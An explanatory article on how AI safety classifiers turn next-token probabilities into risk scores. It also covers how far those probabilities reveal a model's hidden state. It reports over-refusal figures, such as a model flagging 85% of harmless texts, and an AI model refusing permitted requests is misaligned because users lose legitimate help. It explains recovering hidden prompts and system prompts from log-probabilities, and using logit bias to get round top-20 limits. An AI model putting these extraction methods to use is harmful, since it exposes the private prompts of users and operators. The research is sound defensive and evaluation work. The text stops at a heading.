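# Explaining AI safety classifiers from a language model's output probabilities, and what those probabilities leave unexplained

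## What is a safety classifier, and which probabilities can be read from it?

A safety classifier is a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Companies that offer chatbots use these classifiers to screen what users send and what the main model sends back. Earlier moderation tools were mostly small models with a separate output for each kind of harm. Many current classifiers are large language models, which generate a verdict one piece at a time, like any other text. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, so each verdict comes with probabilities that most users of the classifier never see.

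### Tokens, logits and softmax

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

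p(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose a toy vocabulary has only four tokens, and a classifier has just read a suspicious request.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 5 | 148.4 | 0.862 |
| safe | 3 | 20.1 | 0.117 |
| yes | 1 | 2.7 | 0.016 |
| The | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 |

The third column adds up to 172.2, and 148.4 divided by 172.2 gives 0.862. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "unsafe" is two points higher than the logit for "safe", so "unsafe" is *e*² or about 7.4 times as likely. Adding ten points to every logit would not change this ratio.

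The last column is the next-token distribution. To write text, the software picks one token from it (either the most likely one or a random draw), adds that token to the text and runs the model again. Here it would most likely print "unsafe", as it would if that token's probability were only 0.51.

### What a guard model does

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is safe. The protected model is the one that answers users. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a guard model built at Meta, and many later systems follow its pattern. The guard receives a single prompt containing a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI system, the conversation, and the required output format. The first line of its output must be "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single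 token. If the first line is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

The instruction matters because a user's message and the chatbot's response can get different verdicts. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot advises going to the zoo and stealing one. The user's message is safe, but the response is unsafe under the code for criminal planning. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the two tasks in symbols. Prompt classification estimates p(Y | X), the probability of verdict Y given the user's input X, and response classification estimates p(Y | X, R), where R is the response. The category comes in a further step, conditional on the verdict "unsafe".

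The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard for prompts, supplies a signal but does not block anything itself. The surrounding application determines how the signal is used.

Operators have good reason to check both the prompt and the response, because a jailbreak that gets past the input check may still produce a response that the output check catches. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, and others append a string of characters that a search program found. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) notes that harm can also appear without an attack, as when a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides leads to an answer that turns, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making a poison.

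### Lists of forbidden categories

A guard's list of categories is called its taxonomy. Inan and colleagues separate it from the guidelines, which define the boundary between safe and unsafe content within each category. There is no standard taxonomy. Theirs had six categories, while the current version of the guard, Llama Guard 4, has 14, and NVIDIA lists 23 for its Nemotron Safety Guard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives Llama Guard 4's categories the codes S1 to S14, so a verdict may read "unsafe" and then "S1,S2" for violent and non-violent crimes. The same code can mean different things in different guards. S12 is sexual content for Meta but profanity in the NVIDIA prompt reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

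Some developers no longer use a fixed list of categories. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a guard from Mistral AI, argues that content suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental-health platform, and that a guard with built-in categories labels it the same way in both places. With Shieldstral, the operator writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and the guard outputs "yes" or "no".

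The table lists guard models from 2025 and 2026. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Guard model | Developer | Size | Form of the verdict | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | "safe" or "unsafe", then codes | 14 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Alibaba's Qwen team | 0.6, 4, 8 | safe, controversial or unsafe, then a category | 9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | 8 | "safe" or "unsafe" for prompt and response, then categories | 23 |
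| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | OpenAI | 20, 120 | reasoning, then a verdict | operator's own policy |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | 0.6, 8 | category token, then an explanation on demand | 28, extendable |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3 | "yes" or "no" | operator's own question |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Astroware AI | 0.8 | a probability at every token of the response | 46 policies |

Researchers also still compare new guards with older ones, chiefly WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's ShieldGemma, both from 2024.

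### Two places to read a probability

The obvious place to read probabilities is the guard model's verdict. When the guard is about to write "safe" or "unsafe", its next-token distribution gives a probability to each, and Inan and colleagues noted that a classifier score can be read from that first token. If the guard goes on to write category codes, each of those positions also has a distribution.

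The protected model has a next-token distribution too. Just before it answers a request for help with picking a lock, it may give most of the probability to "I", as in "I can't help with that", and a smaller share to "Sure". These probabilities indicate how the reply is likely to start. They depend on what the developers trained the model to refuse, and a model may tend to refuse a harmless request or answer a dangerous one. But an operator who uses them doesn't have to run a second model. *PGuard* (2026) calls guardrails that run a separate safety model "external" and those that take their signal from the protected model "native".

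Some guards compute a probability in an additional output layer instead of taking it from a next-token distribution. HaloGuard 2.0 and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard use such a layer to compute a safety score at each token while the response is still being written. The layer has outputs only for the safety labels, so it gives no probabilities for other tokens.

### How to measure a classifier

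To turn a score into a decision, the operator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and flags every text that scores above it. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low. The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that the guard flags.

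Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open guards on 79,331 texts, of which 54.7% were unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 84.0%. Its precision was 68.8%, which gives an F1 of 75.6%. Their counts also imply a false-positive rate of about 46%, since safe texts made up 45.3% of the total and the safe texts it flagged made up 20.9%. This high rate partly reflects how hard the safe texts were to classify. All of them came from one collection, in which a text counted as safe if an automatic toxicity scorer gave it 0.5 or less. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises the share of unsafe texts to 90.6%, so roughly four fifths of the "safe" texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

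A guard's false-positive rate depends on the safe texts used to measure it, so the rate means little without a description of those texts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The same Qwen3Guard model flagged about 24% of them, WildGuard 23% and Llama Guard 4 about 7%.

The proportion of unsafe texts also matters. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, used a test set of 5,083 real user prompts, of which roughly 7% are toxic. A program that called every prompt safe would be right about 93% of the time, which is why few researchers rely on plain accuracy. On this set, a guard with a false-positive rate of only 5% would raise about 236 false alarms and at most 356 correct ones.

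Unlike F1 and the false-positive rate, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A related measure, AUPRC, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A classifier can rank texts well and still classify them poorly at a particular threshold. On one set of responses, Lek and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 90.9% for the smallest ShieldGemma model but an F1 of 26.2% at the threshold of 0.5. Most unsafe responses probably scored higher than the safe ones but still below 0.5.

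### How risky, what kind of risk, and for what reason?

An "unsafe" verdict alone gives operators, users and auditors too little information. An operator who must choose between blocking a text, sending it to a human reviewer and letting it pass needs to know how risky it is and what kind of risk it poses. A user whose message has disappeared, or an auditor who checks the system afterwards, will want to know why the guard flagged the text.

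A label does not show how risky a text must be to count as unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced the middle label "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. When they counted it as safe instead, with the same guard and texts, the guard's recall fell from 84.0% to 46.8%, its precision rose from 68.8% to 89.1%, and it would have dropped from first place to tenth in their ranking by recall. Mistral AI points out in *Introducing Shieldstral* that a continuous score lets an operator set the threshold or rank texts by confidence. A score of 0.9 means that nine in ten such texts are unsafe only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

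The kind of risk matters because different risks call for different responses. A refusal may be enough for a fraud request. But when a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, the original Llama Guard guidelines count even an entirely supportive response as a violation unless it provides links to health resources. Category codes help identify the kind of risk, but they partly reflect rules for choosing between categories. In the same guidelines, "criminal planning" applies only if no other category fits, so a text that encourages a violent crime belongs under violence, and a reader who sees only the code cannot tell that the text also concerned a crime.

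The reason for a guard's label is the hardest to recover. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) objects that labels and single scores leave it unclear whether a guard recognised a real risk or relied on a spurious correlation in its training data. Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their own guard, HaloGuard 2.0, relied on such a correlation. They tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It was judging the prompt and largely ignoring the response, which could not be seen from an "unsafe" label alone. This was easy to learn from the training data, because about 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token and the prompt was usually enough to predict the label.

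Most guards output only labels and scores. Of the 18 that *TRACE* (2026) evaluated, only three also explain their judgments: Octopus, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard. Some guards reason before giving a verdict, but YuFeng-XGuard outputs the category token first and then, if the operator wants one, an explanation. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have caused it, so even a convincing one needs a separate test of whether it is faithful, that is, whether it identifies what produced the verdict.

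## How much information does a next-token distribution contain?

A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" uses two of the probabilities in a next-token distribution. The tens of thousands of other probabilities also depend on the text the model has just read, and researchers have used them to reconstruct hidden prompts word for word. The last step of the model's computation explains why this is possible.

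### From probabilities back to the hidden state

A language model processes text in layers. The last layer produces a list of D numbers for the current position, the final hidden state *h*. D is 1,024 in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. To compute the logits, the model multiplies *h* by a fixed matrix W, which has one row of D numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If wᵢ is the row for token i, then

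logit of token i = wᵢ · h

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax divides exp(logit) by a sum Z over the whole vocabulary, so in (natural) logarithms

log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Z

Z depends on every logit, but it is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the log-probability of some reference token r therefore removes it:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

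The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, and the right side is a linear function of *h*. Each additional token gives another linear equation, and D independent equations are enough to find the D unknown numbers in *h*. This takes D + 1 tokens, because one serves as the reference.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) states this result as a theorem. Someone who knows W can solve for *h*. Without W, they still have D log-ratios that equal *h* multiplied by a fixed but unknown matrix, which is what "recovering *h* up to a linear map" means. These log-ratios contain the same information as *h*, though the numbers differ. For Qwen3-0.6B, 1,025 of the 151,936 probabilities (less than 0.7%) are enough.

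The idea appeared slightly earlier in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), which observed that a model's outputs fill only a small linear subspace of all possible outputs. The paper used this to estimate, from API queries alone, that D is about 4,096 in OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

### A toy case with two numbers and four tokens

Suppose the hidden state of the four-token classifier from the previous section has just two entries, *h* = (2, 1), and W has these rows, which produce the same logits as before:

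| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.862 |
| safe | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.117 |
| yes | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.016 |
| The | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.006 |

An observer who knows W and the probabilities, but not *h*, can take "The" as the reference. The log-ratio of "unsafe" to "The" is 5 and that of "safe" to "The" is 3. Subtracting the rows gives two equations:

3h₁ − h₂ = 5

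2h₁ − h₂ = 3

The difference between them is h₁ = 2, so h₂ = 1. The observer did not need the probability of "yes" because it follows from the other three.

The choice of tokens matters, however. With "yes" as the reference for "unsafe" and "safe", the equations are 2h₁ = 4 and h₁ = 2. These are equivalent, so h₂ could be anything. The theorem therefore requires the D row differences to be linearly independent, which means the matrix they form has full rank. Nazir and colleagues nearly had this problem when they used the first D tokens of the vocabulary, and switched to D + 100 tokens chosen at random.

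The probabilities must also be exact. The three-decimal values in the table give a solution of about (2.00, 1.02), which is close, but two-decimal values give (1.97, 1.45). Most of that error comes from "The", whose probability rounds up from 0.0058 to 0.01. When a token is rare, a small absolute error in its probability produces a large error in its logarithm.

Commercial interfaces also add noise to the log-probabilities they return. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and got log-probabilities that fluctuated around an average. Providers process requests in batches and on different chips, and both affect the result.

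### Probes as weighted sums of log-probabilities

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a score, u · h + b, from a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state *h* and compares it with a threshold. When *h* is the final hidden state, it is a linear function of D log-ratios, so the probe's score can be rewritten as a weighted sum of log-probabilities, with weights that add up to zero, plus a constant.

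In the toy case, a probe that reads only h₂ becomes

h₂ = 2 log p(unsafe) − 3 log p(safe) + log p(The)

which indeed gives 1. The guard's own log-odds are also a probe of this type. They equal (w_unsafe − w_safe) · h, which in the toy case is simply h₁. A real guard has thousands of such directions, and the log-odds measure one of them.

So a linear probe on the final hidden state can't find any information that the full distribution lacks. A probe on an earlier layer might, because the last layer may have discarded information that the probe uses.

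### Does the hidden state still contain the prompt?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states in a standard transformer language model, so the final state in principle identifies the prompt. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values so small that random initialisation lands in it with probability zero. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two prompts, and gradient descent does not move the model into the set where it is zero. Nikolaou et al. also made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two prompts with the same final state.

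Together with the linear theorem, this means an exact next-token distribution identifies the whole prompt. The proof does not cover models with quantised (coarsely rounded) numbers, which can produce collisions, and it does not give a practical way to recover the prompt from the distribution. Nikolaou and colleagues have a fast algorithm that rebuilds the exact text, but it needs the hidden states at every position of the prompt. They left efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work.

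Even cruder methods can recover input text from hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched for inputs that reproduce the last-layer states of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when the search considered more candidates for each token.

### Reconstructing prompts from probabilities

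Recovering a prompt from a model's outputs is called language model inversion. Morris, Zhao and colleagues were the first to do this from next-token probabilities, in *Language Model Inversion* (2023). They collected 2.33 million prompts, recorded the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave after each one, and trained a second model, with 222 million parameters, to reconstruct the prompt from them. It exactly recovered 26.6% of held-out prompts of up to 64 tokens, and the figure was 23.4% for the chat version of Llama 2.

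They also tested where in the distribution the information is by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and comparing the distributions before and after. When the word was far back in the text, the likely tokens hardly changed, but the 16-bit probabilities still differed. Much of the distribution's information about distant words is in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never write.

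The 2025 method by Nazir and colleagues, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), uses the linear theorem to compress its input, replacing the full list of probabilities with the log-ratios of D + 100 tokens. This makes it practical to include the distributions from several steps of the model's reply, not only the first. A trained inverter, built on the same 2023-era design, then reconstructs the prompt. The table gives the share of prompts it recovered exactly. "Anthropic HH" is a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness that includes much toxic content.

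| Target model | Steps in training / test | General prompts | Code prompts | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 1 / 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 16 / 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 16 / 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 32 / 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 16 / 16 | 30.2% | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 16 / 32 | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

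The inverter was trained only on general prompts, so the other two columns show how well it generalises. It does well on code but poorly on the conversations that most resemble a safety classifier's inputs.

More steps help a great deal, even when the test uses more of them than the training did. Part of the gain comes from the reply itself, because models repeat the prompt in their replies. In one example, the inverter found the word "afraid" in the prompt once the reply had reached "fear". A guard's verdict comes from a single distribution, so the one-step row is the closest comparison.

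Llama 3 was harder to invert than Llama 2, which Nazir and colleagues tentatively attribute to more thorough safety and instruction training. System prompts, the hidden instructions a developer places before the conversation, were harder still. The overlap between recovered and true tokens (token F1) was 88.9% for general prompts to Llama 2 Chat, but 38.3% and 34.1% for two collections of system prompts.

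These rates are lower bounds on what the distributions contain, because a better inverter might recover more. A later comparison shows how much the rate depends on the inverter. When Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the 2023 method as a baseline on Llama 2 Chat in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, it recovered 0.05% of user prompts exactly. They trained it on 15,000 prompts per dataset instead of 2.33 million, which probably explains much of the drop.

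In a 2026 follow-up, *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues no longer use probabilities, so their results don't settle the matter. They trained a model to write text backwards, from the reply to the prompt. They report exact-match scores of 64.8% for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, on 100 test prompts, and 17% for Llama 2 Chat. These scores are not comparable with those of PILS, because "exact match" here must be a looser measure than perfect recovery. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100%, so the average F1 can't be lower than the share of perfect recoveries, but Qwen3's average F1 is 63.6%, below its exact-match score.

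### What is lost when only the top tokens are available

Most commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities return them only for the most likely tokens, commonly up to 20. Twenty tokens give 19 log-ratios, far too few to determine *h* in a model with D = 1,024, and 50 tokens give only 49. The returned tokens also vary from text to text, so a probe that needs the same D + 1 tokens each time can't be computed from them.

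The 20 most likely tokens usually hold most of the probability. *HALT* (2026), which presents a method for detecting hallucinations from log-probabilities, found that they held 95% to 99.7% of it across 12 models. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), however, found that an average of 17.6% was outside the top 20 for a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained for mathematics.

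Nie and colleagues worked out exactly how far two distributions can differ if they agree on everything the interface returns. They measure this by total variation, the largest possible difference in the probability of any set of tokens. If the interface returns true log-probabilities, the answer is in practice just the hidden share, here 0.176. If it returns only relative scores, the observer does not know the hidden share either and must allow for the worst case, in which every hidden token scores as high as the lowest visible one. For K visible tokens out of V, with τ the lowest visible logit and Z_A the sum of exp(logit) over the visible tokens, the maximum difference is

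U = (V − K) exp(τ) ÷ (Z_A + (V − K) exp(τ))

In the toy case with only "unsafe" and "safe" visible, U is 40.2 ÷ 208.7, or about 0.19, while the true hidden share is 0.02. For the mathematics model, the average U is 0.908 with 20 tokens, 0.858 with 50 and 0.809 with 100. The formula allows each hidden logit to take any value up to τ. An observer who knows W could narrow that range, since all the logits must come from the same *h*.

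For prompt recovery, the missing tail matters more than its small probability suggests. When Morris and colleagues kept only the top tokens in the input, their inverter did poorly unless they kept almost the entire distribution, partly because it had been trained on complete lists. The one-step version of PILS does slightly better than their inverter with about 4,200 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. But those tokens are a random selection, most of them very unlikely, and a top-20 list contains almost none of them.

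A customer can sometimes get around the limit with a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to one token's logit. The smallest bias that makes the token the most likely one shows how far its logit was below the top logit. Repeating this search for D + 1 tokens recovers *h*, but it takes many requests. Nazir and colleagues note that some providers have deprecated the setting, which prevents customers from using this method.

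Truncation affects a guard's verdict much less. "Safe" and "unsafe" should normally both be among the top 20 tokens at the position where the guard must write one of them, and their log-odds depend only on those two tokens' probabilities.

### Who can still get log-probabilities?

Access to the leading commercial models has narrowed. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what each model's interface returned:

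| Developer | Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | top 20 |
| OpenAI | o1, GPT-5 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | top 5, in some configurations |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | top 20 |
| Google | Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | none |
| Anthropic | all Claude models | none |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that log-probabilities are available only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and that requesting them at any other setting causes an error. OpenAI states that, among its newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none" but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the rule for GPT-5.4 still holds, the last two return no log-probabilities.

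A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found that the general documentation for both OpenAI's and Google's interfaces gives a limit of 20 tokens, but individual models may not accept this option.

Token probabilities are easier to get from open models. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities, including endpoints for versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral. An operator who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the entire distribution. Most of the guard models in the previous section can be run this way, so the restrictions mainly affect operators who want to read the probabilities of a commercial protected model.

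### Extractable, readable and used information

An inverter can extract information from a distribution that a person can't read there. When Morris and colleagues gave GPT-4 the most likely tokens and some worked examples, it recovered no prompt exactly. Their own inverter turned a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* into one about whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize in the year it was published. The raw probabilities favoured neither title, so someone reading the list of tokens would not have found the book, but the inverter still recovered a question about an American novel, its date and a prize.

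Information can also be present without affecting the verdict. Suppose h₂ in the toy case records whether a text mentions a weapon. The weighted sum of log-probabilities given earlier recovers h₂ perfectly, but the log-odds between "unsafe" and "safe" equal h₁, so changing h₂ alone would not alter them. A probe could therefore detect the mention with complete accuracy, and an auditor who concluded that the guard flagged the text because of it could be wrong. The mention may still have influenced the verdict, since an earlier layer may have used it to compute h₁. Testing this would require changing the mention, or the model's internal representation of it, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

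The injectivity proof implies that this problem is general. If the final hidden state identifies the whole prompt, then every word of the prompt can in principle be recovered from that state, including words that made no difference to the verdict. Being able to recover a word is therefore no evidence that it was a reason for the label.

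## How does a verdict token become a risk score?

A guard model's verdict depends on the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe", and a simple formula converts those log-odds into a score between 0 and 1. Before guard models existed, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) used this method in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* to test whether ordinary language models could recognise toxic text without being trained for the task.

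### Self-diagnosis

Schick and colleagues put a text such as "I'm going to hunt you down!" in quotation marks. Below it they asked whether the text contained a threat, and ended the prompt with "Answer:". They ran the model once and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

score = p(Yes) ÷ (p(Yes) + p(No))

This is the renormalised score. It ignores all other tokens and rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The softmax denominator cancels out, as before, so the score also follows directly from the logits:

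score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)), where d = logit of "Yes" − logit of "No"

The difference d is the log-odds. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99.

GPT-2 generated the test sentences. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, supplied the correct labels for six attributes, including threats, profanity and sexually explicit language. For each attribute, Schick and colleagues took the 10,000 sentences that Perspective rated most likely to have it and the 10,000 it rated least likely. They chose the threshold on 2,000 development examples instead of fixing it at 0.5.

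Accuracy rose with model size. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%, and an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 reached 87.3%. These figures measure agreement with Perspective, whose toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings in an earlier study. The test sets left out sentences in the middle of Perspective's range, which are probably the hardest to judge.

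### The same formula in guard models

A guard model needs a longer template, but the calculation is the same:

1. Insert the text into the template, together with the policy and the permitted labels.
2. Run the model once to get the logits for the next token.
3. Pick out the logits of the two label tokens.
4. Renormalise them with the formula above, using "unsafe" and "safe" in place of "Yes" and "No".
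5. Flag the text if the score reaches the threshold.

For the toy classifier from the first section, the renormalised score is 0.88, slightly above the raw probability of 0.86.

Inan and colleagues use the first token's probability directly instead of renormalising it, and *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses the log-odds of "1" against "0". Log-odds and renormalised scores always rank texts in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. The raw probability of "unsafe" can give a different order, since it also depends on how much probability goes to tokens other than "safe" and "unsafe".

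The guard in *SEALGuard* (2025), built for Southeast Asian languages, takes the most likely first token as its verdict, without using an explicit score. This amounts to a threshold of 0.5, as long as that token is one of the two labels.

Models can lean heavily towards one label, so a threshold of 0.5 can favour that label. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general-purpose models to choose between (A) flagging the content and (B) not flagging it. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. A different threshold might correct some of these errors, but choosing one requires labelled examples, as in self-diagnosis.

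*YuFeng-XGuard* extends the formula to more than two labels. Its guard first writes a category token, which is the verdict. The confidence is that token's share of the total probability of all the category tokens. The guard flags the text only if this confidence reaches the threshold for that category. In the published tests, the threshold was 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

This confidence is the probability of the most likely unsafe category, so it can be lower than the total probability that the text is unsafe. Suppose the guard gives 0.45 to dangerous weapons, 0.40 to terrorism and 0.15 to its label for safe text. The unsafe categories add up to 0.85, but the prompt passes because the most likely one is below the rule's threshold of 0.5.

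### What renormalising hides

Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02. The renormalised score is 0.06 ÷ 0.08 = 0.75. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 would give the same score, but in the first case 92% of the probability is on other tokens. An operator who sees only the score can't tell these cases apart.

The meaning of the missing 92% depends on which tokens it is on. If most of it is on "harmful", the model's most likely answer matches the score but uses a different word. If it is on "This", the model is about to write a sentence, which could give either verdict. If it is on "I", the model may be about to refuse the task.

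Holtzman, West and colleagues named competition between synonyms "surface form competition" in their 2021 paper *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer but have to share its probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple test for whether this could matter. If the probability outside the label set is smaller than the gap between the two most likely labels, synonyms cannot change the verdict, because the runner-up would still be behind even if it received all the outside probability. With "unsafe" at 0.55 and "safe" at 0.35, the gap is 0.20 and only 0.10 is outside, so the verdict passes the test. The example above fails it, with a gap of 0.04 and 0.92 outside.

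The probability that falls outside the labels varies greatly between models. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) measured it in seven general-purpose models that read images as well as text, in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They used the labels "U" and "S" and wrote 15 versions of the prompt, each telling the model to begin with the label. The table gives averages for two test sets, UnsafeBench and HoliSafe-Bench, in that order. The last two columns concern the effect of wording, discussed below.

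| Model | Probability on the two labels | Standard deviation of the score across prompts | AUROC on UnsafeBench, worst to best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.998 / 0.999 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.49–0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.43–0.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.49–0.79 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.933 / 0.966 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.47–0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.983 / 0.924 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.35–0.81 |
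| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.681 / 0.730 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.49–0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.860 / 0.588 | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.52–0.71 |

Renormalising discards almost none of the probability for the Qwen models, but it discards 41% on average for Llama 3.2 on HoliSafe-Bench. An operator can detect this loss by recording the sum of the label probabilities next to each score.

### Which tokens count as the label?

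"Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space are usually three different tokens, so a formula that uses only one of them leaves out the probability of the others. *Granite Guardian* (2024), the report on a guard from IBM, adds up the probabilities of all the variants of "Yes" and, separately, of "No" among the 20 most likely tokens, then rescales the two sums so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.30 for "Yes", 0.25 for "yes", 0.40 for "No" and 0.01 for "no". Using only the capitalised forms gives a risk probability of 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43, but including the lowercase forms gives 0.55 ÷ 0.96 = 0.57. Granite Guardian takes its label from the first generated token, so here it would output "No" with a 57% probability of risk.

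Some label words are not single tokens, unlike Llama Guard's "safe" and "unsafe". *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that "toxic" splits into "to" and "xic" in Qwen3.5. In one of its experiments, a model answered "ancient" to all 200 questions, but a program that checked only the first token counted none of these answers because the word was split into "an" and "cient".

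When a verdict word spans several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Equivalently, its log probability is the sum of theirs. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) computes this for "SUPPORTS" (three tokens) and "REFUTES" (two), and reports that the most likely first token occasionally belongs to the less likely word. For instance, "S" might have a probability of 0.50 and "REF" 0.45. If the rest of "SUPPORTS" follows "S" only 60% of the time, because many other words start with "S", the whole word has a probability of 0.30. If the rest of "REFUTES" almost always follows "REF", that word has a probability of nearly 0.45.

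The choice of label words can also bias the score, because a model may give one word a higher probability whatever the text. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability in the same task context without the specific question. Suppose a safety template with no text in it gives "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.20, and adding a text changes these to 0.55 and 0.30. The uncorrected score is 0.65, which favours "Yes". But the text made "Yes" slightly less likely and "No" one and a half times as likely, so "No" scores higher after the correction.

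In self-diagnosis, the labels "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false" gave about the same accuracy as "Yes" and "No". Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt severely reduced accuracy in almost all the models, while removing the quotation marks reduced it only slightly.

### How much does the wording of the template matter?

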